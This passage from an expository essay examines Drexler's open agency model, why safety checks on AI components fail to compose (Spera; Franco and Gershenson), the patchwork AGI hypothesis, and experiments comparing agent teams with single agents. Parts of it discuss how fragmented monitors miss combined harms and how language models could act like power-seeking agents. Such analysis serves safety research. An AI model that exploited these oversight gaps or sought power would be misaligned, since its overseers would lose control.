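Drexler's main answer to the worry about a single overseer is in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). An "agency" here is an arrangement of roles, like a government agency, and it is open because its plans are visible to people outside the systems that wrote them. The work goes through several stages:

1. People state a goal, and several generative models each propose plans for it.
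2. Other systems compare and criticise the plans, and people choose one with their help.
3. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules.
4. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Suppose the hospital wants to shorten its waiting list. One model might propose evening clinics, and another might propose sending mild cases to family doctors. A critic could point out that the second plan relies on urgency scores that ignore dates. The managers would then choose evening clinics, and the booking agent would get permission to fill those slots for one month, while the model that proposed the clinics would have no access to the calendar.

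This deals with Dai's planner, because people read its plan before anyone acts on it. But it doesn't stop somebody else from connecting a planner straight to an executor. Drexler says that dangerous agents remain a threat in a world of open agencies, and that preventing them may require more cooperation than people can easily achieve.

Speed and cost are further problems. A commenter under the post doubted that open agencies would be fast enough to defeat a hostile AI system, and noted that their parts would still be under pressure to win larger budgets. A defender of the model estimated that it would need perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware per answer, which a firm might accept where it would be liable for mistakes. The defender also suggested having AI systems evaluate the plans to save time. But people would then be in the position of Ngo's chief executive, who stays in the process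 but no longer decides anything.

Drexler has since developed these ideas in *AI Prospects*, an essay series that began in June 2024. His summary of the series, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, appeared around the start of 2026. It describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct, and proposes the same division between competing planners, human decisions and bounded execution. It relies mainly on an analogy with human institutions, which have put spacecraft on the Moon without any one person understanding everything. It does not report a test of an AI agency built this way.

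### Translators that can plan routes

Drexler argued that an efficient translation system would lose any ability it didn't need, such as planning a driving route. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) summarised the idea by saying that a superintelligent Google Translate "would just be a translation app". But general language models can now both translate letters and plan a route. Developers never optimised them for translation alone, so nothing in their training removed their other abilities.

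Developers have found it easier to train one model on almost everything and then adapt it. This counts heavily against Drexler's forecast about how services would be built, but less against his claim about optimisation, since a developer who trained a network only on translation, with a strong penalty for using computation, might still get a system that can't plan a route. In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas language models showed how one general technology can provide translation, summaries, medical answers and code. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because instructions and extra training can fit a general model to a narrow role.

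Readers disagree about how much of the original model still holds. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after the report, keeps much of it but criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. A commenter on the post went further, seeing a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, instead credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells a large general model. Both readings fit the same products, since one general model can underlie many services.

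### What survives when only permissions are bounded

Drexler writes that in an open agency "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so large and very capable models could fill every role. In that case, the limits on each role come from its permissions. This changes some of his safeguards more than others.

| Safeguard | If the service's ability is bounded | If only its permissions are bounded |
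|---|---|---|
| Training removes unneeded abilities | The translator can't plan a route | The translator can plan one if something prompts it to |
| The operator withholds information | The service lacks both the patient's details and most medical knowledge | The service lacks the patient's details but can infer a lot from what it receives |
| Developers test a fixed version | Testers have a narrow range of behaviour to cover | Testers have to consider much more that the model could do |
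| The task ends | The service can do little except its task | The limit holds only while the model keeps to its task |
| Critics differ from one another | Separate training gives them different weaknesses | Copies of one model may share weaknesses |

The argument that a bounded task gives no reason to seek power still holds in principle, because it depends on the task and not on the system's ability. However, Drexler called the lesson of language models "far from reassuring" on this point. They have learned to imitate many kinds of people, so they could act like a power-seeking agent even if their task gave them no reason to. Limiting a model's abilities would guard against this, but a written description of its task may not.

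Permissions have some advantages for governance. The hospital can list which systems have a login for the calendar, and it can cancel a login in seconds. It is much harder to establish what a general model cannot do, because a model may fail a test only because the tester prompted it badly. Permissions also work on models that nobody fully understands. But they depend on somebody setting them correctly and keeping them correct.

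### The economics of specialised and general models

Whether AI services will again be bounded in ability depends partly on price. In a 2025 position paper, Nvidia researchers argued that small language models suit much of the work inside AI agents, because agents repeat a few narrow jobs that small models can do cheaply. Nvidia has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells the chips that run AI models and benefits if cheaper agents lead to more of them. In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler had likewise pointed to a training method that let much smaller, task-specific models outperform large ones.

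Firms can combine both kinds through routing, which means sending each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Suppose every request goes first to a small model at cost *c*, a check of its answer costs *k*, and a fraction *f* of requests then go on to a large model at cost *C*. Routing is cheaper than always using the large model when

*c* + *k* + *fC* < *C*

In an example with invented prices, the large model costs 10p per request, and the small model and the check cost 1p each. If every request goes through the small model and the check, and 30% also need the large model, the average cost is 5p, half the cost of using the large model for every request. But if the check misses an extra error in 1% of requests, and each error costs the firm £5, the errors add 5p per request and cancel the saving.

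A specialised model also has fixed costs. If building and maintaining it costs £10,000 and it saves 5p per request, it needs 200,000 requests to pay for itself. If the large model's price then halves, the saving falls to 1.5p and it needs about 667,000 requests. Specialised models therefore best suit common, stable tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A general model is better for rare tasks, and one upgrade can improve all the services built on it. It may also avoid some handovers, such as the one in which the hospital lost the date.

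Drexler expects specialisation to win much of this competition. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), he describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised fields, and argues that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, also favour specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). In his later summary, Drexler says that systems with several components have become dominant, citing a February 2024 post from Berkeley AI Research. That post is old for a claim about 2026, and a developer can build such a system from repeated calls to a single general model.

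Cheap small models would not fully restore limits on what AI services can do. A small language model trained on general text can still try to plan a route, though it may do it badly, so a firm that divides its work among ten such models still has to control what each one can access.

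## How limited parts can add up to an ability none of them has

A firm can control what each of its services can access and still not know what they can do together. For example, suppose service A turns *a* into *b*, and service B turns *b* and *c* into *d*. Somebody who holds *a* and *c* can use A and then B to get *d*, which neither service alone could produce from *a* and *c*.

| Services available | What the holder of *a* and *c* can obtain |
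|---|---|
| A only | *b* |
| B only | Nothing new, because *b* is missing |
| A and B | *b*, and then *d* |

If *d* is something nobody should have, A and B would both appear safe when tested separately, because neither can reach *d* from *a* and *c* by itself. The ability to produce *d* is an emergent capability, which here means an ability that a combination has but none of its members has alone. Writers on AI also use the term for something different, a skill that appears suddenly in one model as developers make it larger.

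In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by matching two datasets. The state had released hospital records of its employees to researchers, without names but with each patient's date of birth, sex and postcode. The voter roll for Cambridge, which anyone could buy, listed the same three details next to each voter's name.

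In the model, *a* is a health record without a name, *b* is the three details, *c* is the voter roll and *d* is a named person's medical history. Both services could be ordinary office software: service A any program that picks out the details from a record, and service B any program that looks people up in a list. Removing the names protected patients only from people who had no list to compare the records with.

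Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a formal version of this result for AI agents. The model consists of capabilities and rules, and under each rule an agent that has certain capabilities gains another. To find out what an agent can reach, one applies every rule that fits, adds the results and repeats until nothing new appears. An agent is safe if this process never produces a forbidden capability. The proof needs just one rule, under which two capabilities together yield a forbidden third. Two agents that have one of these capabilities each are safe separately but not together. Spera concludes that checking components one at a time can never guarantee that the whole is safe, and acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old.

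Spera also claims that the effect requires a rule with at least two inputs, which is true in this model because every agent can use every rule. But if the services themselves are the rules, as A and B are, a simple chain is enough. If one service turns *a* into *b* and another turns *b* into *d*, together they can turn *a* into *d*, though neither can do so alone.

To estimate how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections in which AI agents use several tools. An automated method found that 42.6% of the tasks included a step that needed several earlier results at once. Two people labelled a sample from one collection and mostly agreed with each other, but this doesn't rule out a systematic error in the automated method. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more collections but had no results from them yet. Spera works for a company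 and has filed for a patent on the method. Even if the figure is right, most joint requirements are harmless. For example, a travel agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary.

### Testing every combination

A firm with 30 services could test every pair, since there are only 30 × 29 / 2 = 435. But a harmful combination might need three services, or twelve. Each service is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2³⁰ possible groups, of which 1,073,741,793 contain two or more services. Testing all of these at one per second would take about 34 years.

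One calculation can sometimes show that all billion groups are safe. In Spera's model, adding capabilities never reduces what a group can reach, so if all 30 services together can't reach anything forbidden, no smaller group can either.

If the 30 together are unsafe, the firm needs to know which smaller groups to prevent. It can check whether a group is a smallest unsafe group, meaning one that becomes safe if any member leaves, by running the calculation once for the group and once more with each member removed. Spera claims that this check is computationally hard, which seems to be mistaken. The difficulty is the number of such groups, which can be huge. If the 30 services form 15 pairs of interchangeable products, and a forbidden result needs one product from each pair, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 smallest unsafe groups.

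The shortcut works only with a complete list of the rules, and testers usually run tests because they don't have one. It also applies only to what a group is able to do, not to the mistakes it makes. If the hospital added a service that restores missing dates to the symptom list, the chain would be safer, so the full group could be safe even if the chain without that service was not.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that a regulator cannot separate all the safe pairs of agents from all the unsafe ones by approving agents individually and letting firms combine them freely. Suppose two agents send messages and two receive them, and each sender triggers harmful behaviour in a different receiver but is safe with the other one. To allow both safe pairs, the regulator has to approve all four agents, which also allows the two harmful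 pairs. Leaving some agents off the list could prevent this, but it would also ban harmless combinations.

The alternative is to check the whole system. Franco and Gershenson show that this is possible in principle if memory, messages and running time are all limited, because a tester can simulate the agents until they either do something forbidden or repeat an earlier state. But each added agent multiplies the number of joint states, so three agents with 1,000 states each have a billion. In the worst case the problem is intractable even when every agent is simple enough to check fully on its own. Typical systems may be easier to check, and Franco and Gershenson don't claim that safe agents are impossible to build. They also point out that agents often belong to different parties. Each party's monitor then covers only part of what happens, however good it is at recognising danger.

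### Errors in long chains

A combination that is able to do something may not do it reliably. If a task takes 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

This assumes that errors are independent, that nothing catches them and that any error spoils the result. For the chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.95% of the time. Adding checks between steps is often easier. If the checks catch nine errors in ten, and somebody corrects those errors, each step fails 0.1% of the time and the chain succeeds about 98% of the time.

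Without the independence assumption, the chain's success rate can be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 80% if no two steps ever fail on the same case, because the 20 error rates of 1% add up. It is 99% if all 20 steps fail on the same cases. Correlated errors, which weaken a group of critics, therefore help a chain. If every service at the hospital fails on the same few badly written letters, the chain handles the rest correctly.

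Unreliability gives little protection against misuse. Someone who can tell whether an attempt worked, and can retry with an independent chance of failure, will succeed within two attempts about 97% of the time. A patient doesn't have this advantage, because their letter goes through the chain only once.

### Secure systems that leak when connected

Computer security researchers were studying this kind of failure in the 1980s. They wanted to build computers that could handle secret and public information together without revealing secrets to public users. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a test called noninterference, which a system passes if removing all its secret inputs leaves its public outputs unchanged.

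This definition works for deterministic systems, whose inputs determine their outputs. Other systems may produce different outputs from the same inputs, so researchers developed a looser version called deducibility security. Under this version, nothing a public user observes should rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether security properties survive when systems are connected. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a technical report that McCullough co-wrote, describe two machines that lose deducibility security when connected.

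Each machine receives secret messages and sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times. It counts both kinds together. After a public "stop" signal, it publicly reports whether its count is odd or even. This is safe when the machine is alone, because a public user who sees "odd" can't tell whether somebody sent the machine a secret message or it produced an extra one itself.

Now suppose the machines are connected so that each one's outgoing secret messages go to the other. If they exchange three messages and receive none from outside, both count three and announce "odd". If one machine also receives a secret message from outside, it counts four and announces "even" while the other still announces "odd". A public user who hears both announcements then knows that somebody outside sent a secret message. The unpredictable messages had hidden the outside ones, but both machines now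 count the same unpredictable messages, so only outside messages can make their announcements differ.

*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property, restrictiveness, which still holds when restrictive systems are connected. A restrictive system must respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input arrived just before it. The machines above fail this test because a secret message just before the "stop" signal changes what they announce. Brackin and colleagues note that restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property for the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered. Only the looser version of noninterference, for unpredictable systems, can be lost when systems are connected. Services built on language models usually belong with the unpredictable systems, because the models choose their words partly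 at random.

How the systems are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when systems are connected without feedback, so that nothing a system sends out can come back to affect it. The two machines have feedback because they send messages in both directions. The hospital's fixed chain has none, because each service only passes its result forward, whereas agents in open exchange may send many messages back and forth. Noninterference concerns only secrecy, though, so a chain without feedback can still fail in other ways, as the hospital's did when a date failed to get through.

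### When guarantees carry over

Engineers can sometimes prove that a combination of components will work without testing it as a whole. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component comes with a guarantee of what it will do if its surroundings meet certain conditions. Whoever connects the components then checks that something in the system ensures each condition is met.

This method would have caught the hospital's missing date. The scoring service gives correct scores only if every recent symptom arrives with its date, but the extraction service is not specified to provide dates. Anyone who compared the two specifications would have found this gap and could have fixed it before the first letter arrived.

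If two components depend on each other and each is guaranteed to behave well only if the other does, both could behave badly without violating either guarantee. The solution is to guarantee that each component behaves well at the first step, and at every later step if the other has behaved well up to then. Neither can then be the first to behave badly, so both behave well at every step.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why a well-known version of this method, by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, doesn't directly apply to secrecy. Their version covers properties that each possible run of a system either has or lacks, such as "the score is always between 1 and 5". If every run has such a property, removing some of the possible runs can't break it. Removing runs can break secrecy, because secrecy depends on what else the system could have done. For example,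 a system that might produce any public output at random reveals nothing about its secret inputs. If a developer restricts it to the runs in which the public output happens to match the secret input, it reveals everything, although each of those runs was possible before.

Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, adapted conditional promises to secrecy. They argued that a property strong enough to hold however the components are connected may be too strict to require of each one, and that it is better to consider how they will actually connect.

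Language models create a more basic problem, since it is hard to promise anything precise about their output. A translation firm can guarantee that its service always returns text, or keeps it under some length, but not that every translation is accurate. At best it can promise an error rate on letters like the ones it tested. Such promises can be combined into a weaker one about the whole system. If each of four services makes errors on at most 1% of letters, then at least 96% of letters pass through all four without an error, even if the errors are not independent. The calculation fails if the hospital starts receiving letters of a different kind.

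### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues extended the idea of combined abilities to general intelligence. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of systems, none of which has it alone. They describe this form of AGI as a "state of affairs" in a developed economy of agents.

The hypothesis starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may solve a problem that would challenge someone with a doctorate and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and in the code around their models, so they have different gaps. A network can send each task to the agent best at it. If no single agent can do the task, the network can divide it, rephrase it or have several agents work on it together. Dividing the work also avoids some limits of a single system, such as how much text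 a model can handle at once. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI collectives to coordinate better than human organisations in some ways, because agents can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator could deal with every member directly instead of through layers of managers.

None of this can happen unless agents can find and contact one another. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that the spread of protocols such as MCP and A2A may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills. The timing would depend partly on the cost of connecting agents and reorganising work around them. If that cost stays high, the network will stay sparse, but if it falls almost to zero, the network could become complex faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with electricity and information technology, where firms first paid to reorganise and saw measured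 productivity fall before it rose.

General ability might build up gradually as agents gain skills, or arrive suddenly if somebody introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing tasks and choosing agents. In the sudden case, the agents themselves could be unchanged, just as services A and B could exist for years before anyone connected them. General ability could also emerge through open exchange, without a central orchestrator. The network might also include people. If the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

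The hypothesis assumes that the agents' gaps are in different places and that the work divides into pieces, which Ngo doubted in his comments on Drexler. It also assumes that errors don't build up so quickly that long chains become useless, and that no single model becomes general first. Tomašev and colleagues support this last assumption partly with the limited length of the tasks that agents can complete. They cite a time horizon of under three hours for most models on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, has since reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because better individual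 models also make better members of a network, but it makes it less clear that a network would become general first.

Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards for such a network, including controlled markets for agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists large collectives of agents among four possible routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence, which it describes informally as a system more capable than large human organisations.

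### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A company that builds a single general system can test it before release, but a network has no release date and may have no owner to run the test. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest looking for what they call collective capability signatures. The main criterion is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.

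Tomašev and colleagues propose three measurements. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They could also study the interaction graph, a record of which systems call, pay or send data to which others, drawn as points and links. A stable cluster of agents that constantly exchange large amounts of data might be turning into what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core". Because general ability might grow continuously, with no clear moment of arrival, they recommend watching trends as well as thresholds.

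The main criterion is hard to apply because an agent can fail a task for different reasons. If the agents that produce the financial report in Tomašev and colleagues' example are all copies of one general model with different tools, one copy with all the tools might be able to write the report alone. In that case, the group would have overcome only a limit on which tools each copy was allowed to use, and counting this as a new collective ability would exaggerate what the network had achieved. In controlled experiments on teams, researchers can make a fair comparison by giving a single agent the same tools and amount of computing as the group.

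A group that writes financial reports has one ability its members lack, but a thousand such groups might have a thousand abilities without any group being able to take on an unfamiliar task. Tomašev and colleagues don't say how many kinds of task a group must handle to be broad enough. The interaction graph would also be incomplete in open exchange, because each firm has records only of its own dealings.

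### Roles that appear at a threshold

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, preprint, September 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a population of agents could suddenly become organised. The agents repeatedly meet in pairs, and each chooses to go or to defer, like two drivers at a narrow bridge.

| | Other agent goes | Other agent defers |
|---|---|---|
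| **This agent goes** | Each gets −1 | This agent gets 6, the other gets 2 |
| **This agent defers** | This agent gets 2, the other gets 6 | Each gets 3 |

The agents do best on average when one goes and the other defers, which gives them a mean of 4 each. If they can't tell who should go, the stable strategy is for each to go or defer with equal probability, which gives a mean of only 2.5. Knowing their roles therefore raises each agent's mean by 1.5 per meeting.

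In the model, each agent carries a record of its past actions, and other agents can read this record imperfectly. When two agents meet, each compares its own record with the other's. The one that appears to have the stronger history of going goes again, and the other defers. Their choices then update their records. Whether this produces lasting roles depends on a quantity called the loop gain, which in simplified form is

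loop gain = persistence × cognitive capacity × channel fidelity × strength of convention

Persistence is how long the records last, cognitive capacity is how well agents use what they observe, and channel fidelity is how accurately they can read one another's records. The last factor is the strength of the shared convention that links a record to a role. Chance differences between agents fade if the loop gain is below 1, but if it is above 1, each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, and the population splits into agents that usually go and agents that usually defer.

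Suppose the loop gain is 0.8. A platform that improves channel fidelity by 30% raises it to 1.04, which is over the threshold, so roles appear. The agents' records change as they settle into roles, but their abilities stay the same. More capable agents would also raise the loop gain, and in the model one improvement can substitute for the other. Halving the noise in what agents read has the same effect on their choices as letting them make four times as many observations before each choice.

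Real agents would meet in many settings, each with its own convention. Puelma Touzel finds that roles can then appear one setting at a time, in a sequence observers could follow, or in an avalanche without warning, depending on the relative strengths of the conventions.

The mathematics assumes a very large population, frequent meetings with changing partners, and little random variation in the records. It also fixes what each convention is about, so agents can strengthen a convention but can't invent one. Agents must gain from taking opposite roles, as they do at a narrow bridge but not in every kind of work. Puelma Touzel illustrates the theory with 2,500 simulated agents that follow its equations and are not language models.

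Puelma Touzel presents the model as a mechanism for the sudden form of patchwork AGI. This assumes that the result extends well beyond the simulation, in which agents only settle into two complementary roles in a simple game. A patchwork AGI would have to do any task that people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues argue from examples and from comparisons with firms and markets, and Puelma Touzel argues from equations and a simulation, so neither the hypothesis nor the model is an observation. If deployed agents did behave like the simulated ones, a platform could push them over the threshold just by improving how they read one another's records, and retesting each agent's abilities would not reveal the change.

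## Controlled experiments on teams of AI systems

Researchers can test whether combining AI systems adds an ability by giving the same tasks to a team and to a single system. The teams are usually a few language-model agents that have different instructions and exchange messages or pass on results. How well they do depends heavily on the task. In one large comparison, teams with an orchestrator scored nearly twice as high as a single agent on financial analysis but half as high on a planning game.

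### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran that comparison at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and instructions:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
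- In a centralised team, the agents communicate only with an orchestrator.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate directly with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct exchange.

The table gives the average share of tasks that single agents and centralised teams completed.

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
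| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The financial tasks are easy to divide. One agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, a third looked at the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent made the same kinds of search one after another and covered less material. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the blocks. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on these tasks.

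The average change across all tasks and team structures was −0.3%. The results support part of Ngo's objection to Drexler, that some work does not divide well, but they also show that some valuable work does.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks, but their evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. They fitted a statistical model to the results, and the term that represents the effect is no longer reliable once they allow for having only six sets of tasks. Scores are still reliably higher on tasks where single agents also score well, but that is to be expected. Individual scores are also uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way on the two sets with only 20 tasks each, software repair and command-line work. If the threshold is real, newer models will gain less from teams than the ones in the experiment,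 the strongest of which were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than triples its turns. In their tests of two Gemini models in teams of up to nine agents, the weaker model did best with seven agents, and decentralised teams of the stronger model did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly reports that, in teams building applications, the amount of text each agent processed was lowest at about eight agents and rose after that.

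### How errors spread and where they begin

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The difference in failed tasks is much smaller. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%, which is 1.18 times the single-agent rate.

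A team's structure affected which mistakes it made. Single agents left out facts they had already established at rates of 16% to 25%, depending on the setting, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. An orchestrator that sees all the pieces can notice when one is missing, whereas nobody at the hospital noticed that the date was lost. Hybrid teams had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, against 1.8% for centralised teams, so the additional channels between agents also created problems. The independent teams were handicapped because nothing in their design compared the agents' answers, and a version that put those answers to a vote might have done better.

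Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used expert annotators in a close study of 150 records of AI teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The full collection has more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks for building teams. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled these records, so the agreement among people does not guarantee that all the labels are right.

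*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists individual failures from this classification. An example from each group could occur at the hospital:

| Group | Example of a failure | How it could look at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its instructions | The translator summarises the letter instead of translating it |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent continues without clearing up an ambiguity | The scoring service treats undated pain as long-standing |
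| Task verification | An agent approves a wrong result | A checker passes the translation that lacks the "not" |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the classification to its own agents and found that 44.2% of the failures were in system design, 32.3% between agents and 23.5% in verification. Other teams would have a different mix of failures.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases from teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one, the agents criticised each other's answers until they abandoned a correct minority view. In another, later agents did not check that earlier ones had found real evidence, and the team gave a confident probability based on very little evidence.

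Many failures have more ordinary causes. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a shared code library for such experiments, examined one method of building teams, using a fairly small model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the failures were answers in a format the software could not read.

None of these classifications has a control group. A single agent can also ignore instructions or stop too early, so a count of failures in teams can't show how many of them teamwork caused. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, but the same lapses may also be common in conversations that ended in a right one.

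### Extra computation and repeated tries

A team usually processes more text than a single agent. Developers measure this in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes, and each token takes computing time. If a team does better, the extra tokens might explain it.

Centralised teams seem to have used about three times as many tokens as single agents, although Kim and colleagues say that they gave teams and single agents equal token budgets. We can infer this because both completed about the same share of tasks, but single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token by the paper's own measure. Some of the teams' gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The teams probably had more computation in Minecraft too, which makes their losses there look worse.

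Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4 that directs agents running on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. This team beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed.

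Anthropic did not equalise the budgets, and it says that such teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic found that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Early versions also wasted tokens. Some started 50 agents for a simple question. In another case, vague instructions led two agents to duplicate research on supply chains while a third studied a chip shortage from 2021.

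The gain is real even if it comes from extra computation. A single agent can only process a limited amount of text at once, so a team can use tokens that one agent would have no room for. But a firm or regulator that wants to know where an ability comes from needs a study with the right comparisons.

| Possible explanation of the team's gain | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The team used more computation | One agent with the team's total budget |
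| The team had more chances to succeed | Several separate tries by one agent, with the same method of choosing an answer |
| The team had more tools or information | One agent with everything the team could reach |
| One member did all the useful work | The strongest member alone |

Repeated tries can have a large effect. If an agent solves 35% of tasks and its tries are independent, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is

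1 − 0.65³ ≈ 0.73

That is higher than the 63.1% that centralised teams achieved in financial analysis. The calculation is generous, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks and something has to recognise the right answer. Still, the independent teams in Kim and colleagues' study completed about 55% of the financial tasks without any communication between members. Parallel work alone therefore produced about 70% of the centralised teams' gain, and the orchestrator added the rest.

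Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They limited thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and gave each team the same total as a single agent. The questions came from two collections, and each required linking several facts. Tran and Kiela tested four models and five team designs. The table shows average accuracy for three of the designs at three budgets.

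| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Team that works in sequence | Two agents that debate | Separate tries and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Teams outperformed the single agent only at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, and Tran and Kiela discount that result because so few tokens leave almost no room for reasoning. The single agent did better at 1,000 tokens, and most team designs nearly matched it at 10,000. These budgets are upper limits rather than the amounts used, and the Gemini models' reports of their own token use were unreliable.

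Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team writes from *C*. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The theorem says that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an agent that uses the full text perfectly can do at least as well as one that reads only messages summarizing it.

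That condition is demanding. A mathematics problem may contain all the information needed to solve it, yet many readers will still fail. The theorem also doesn't apply when agents search in different places, since the team then has information that the single agent lacks. Tran and Kiela tested the condition of perfect use by replacing some of the text's tokens with random ones. With 30% replaced, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the team that worked in sequence was clearly ahead. Dividing the work seems to help when a single agent would otherwise lose track of what matters.

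Their error analysis also suggests that choosing between the single agent's answer and the team's could work better than relying on either alone. On 1,175 questions with one Gemini model, only the single agent was right on 124, only the sequential team was right on 72, and both were right on 265. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would score 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team. Choosing between two separate tries by the single agent might give a similar gain, so this is not yet evidence that the gain requires a team.

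### Measuring synergy

Even with equal budgets, a comparison of scores can't show whether the members of a team complement one another. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure this through synergy, which is information that several parts provide only jointly. A light that is on when exactly one of two switches is up gives a simple example. If somebody sets each switch by tossing a coin, the position of one switch reveals nothing about the light, but the two positions together determine it. Measured in bits,

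*I*(first switch; light) = 0

*I*(second switch; light) = 0

*I*(both switches; light) = 1

The entire bit of information is synergy. Two accurate thermometers in the same room show the opposite pattern, called redundancy, because both give the same information.

Riedl studied groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others picked. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their numbers by the same amount, the total can swing back and forth past the target. They do better if they settle into different roles, with some adjusting a lot and others staying still.

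One of the measures asks whether the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the agents' separate guesses can explain:

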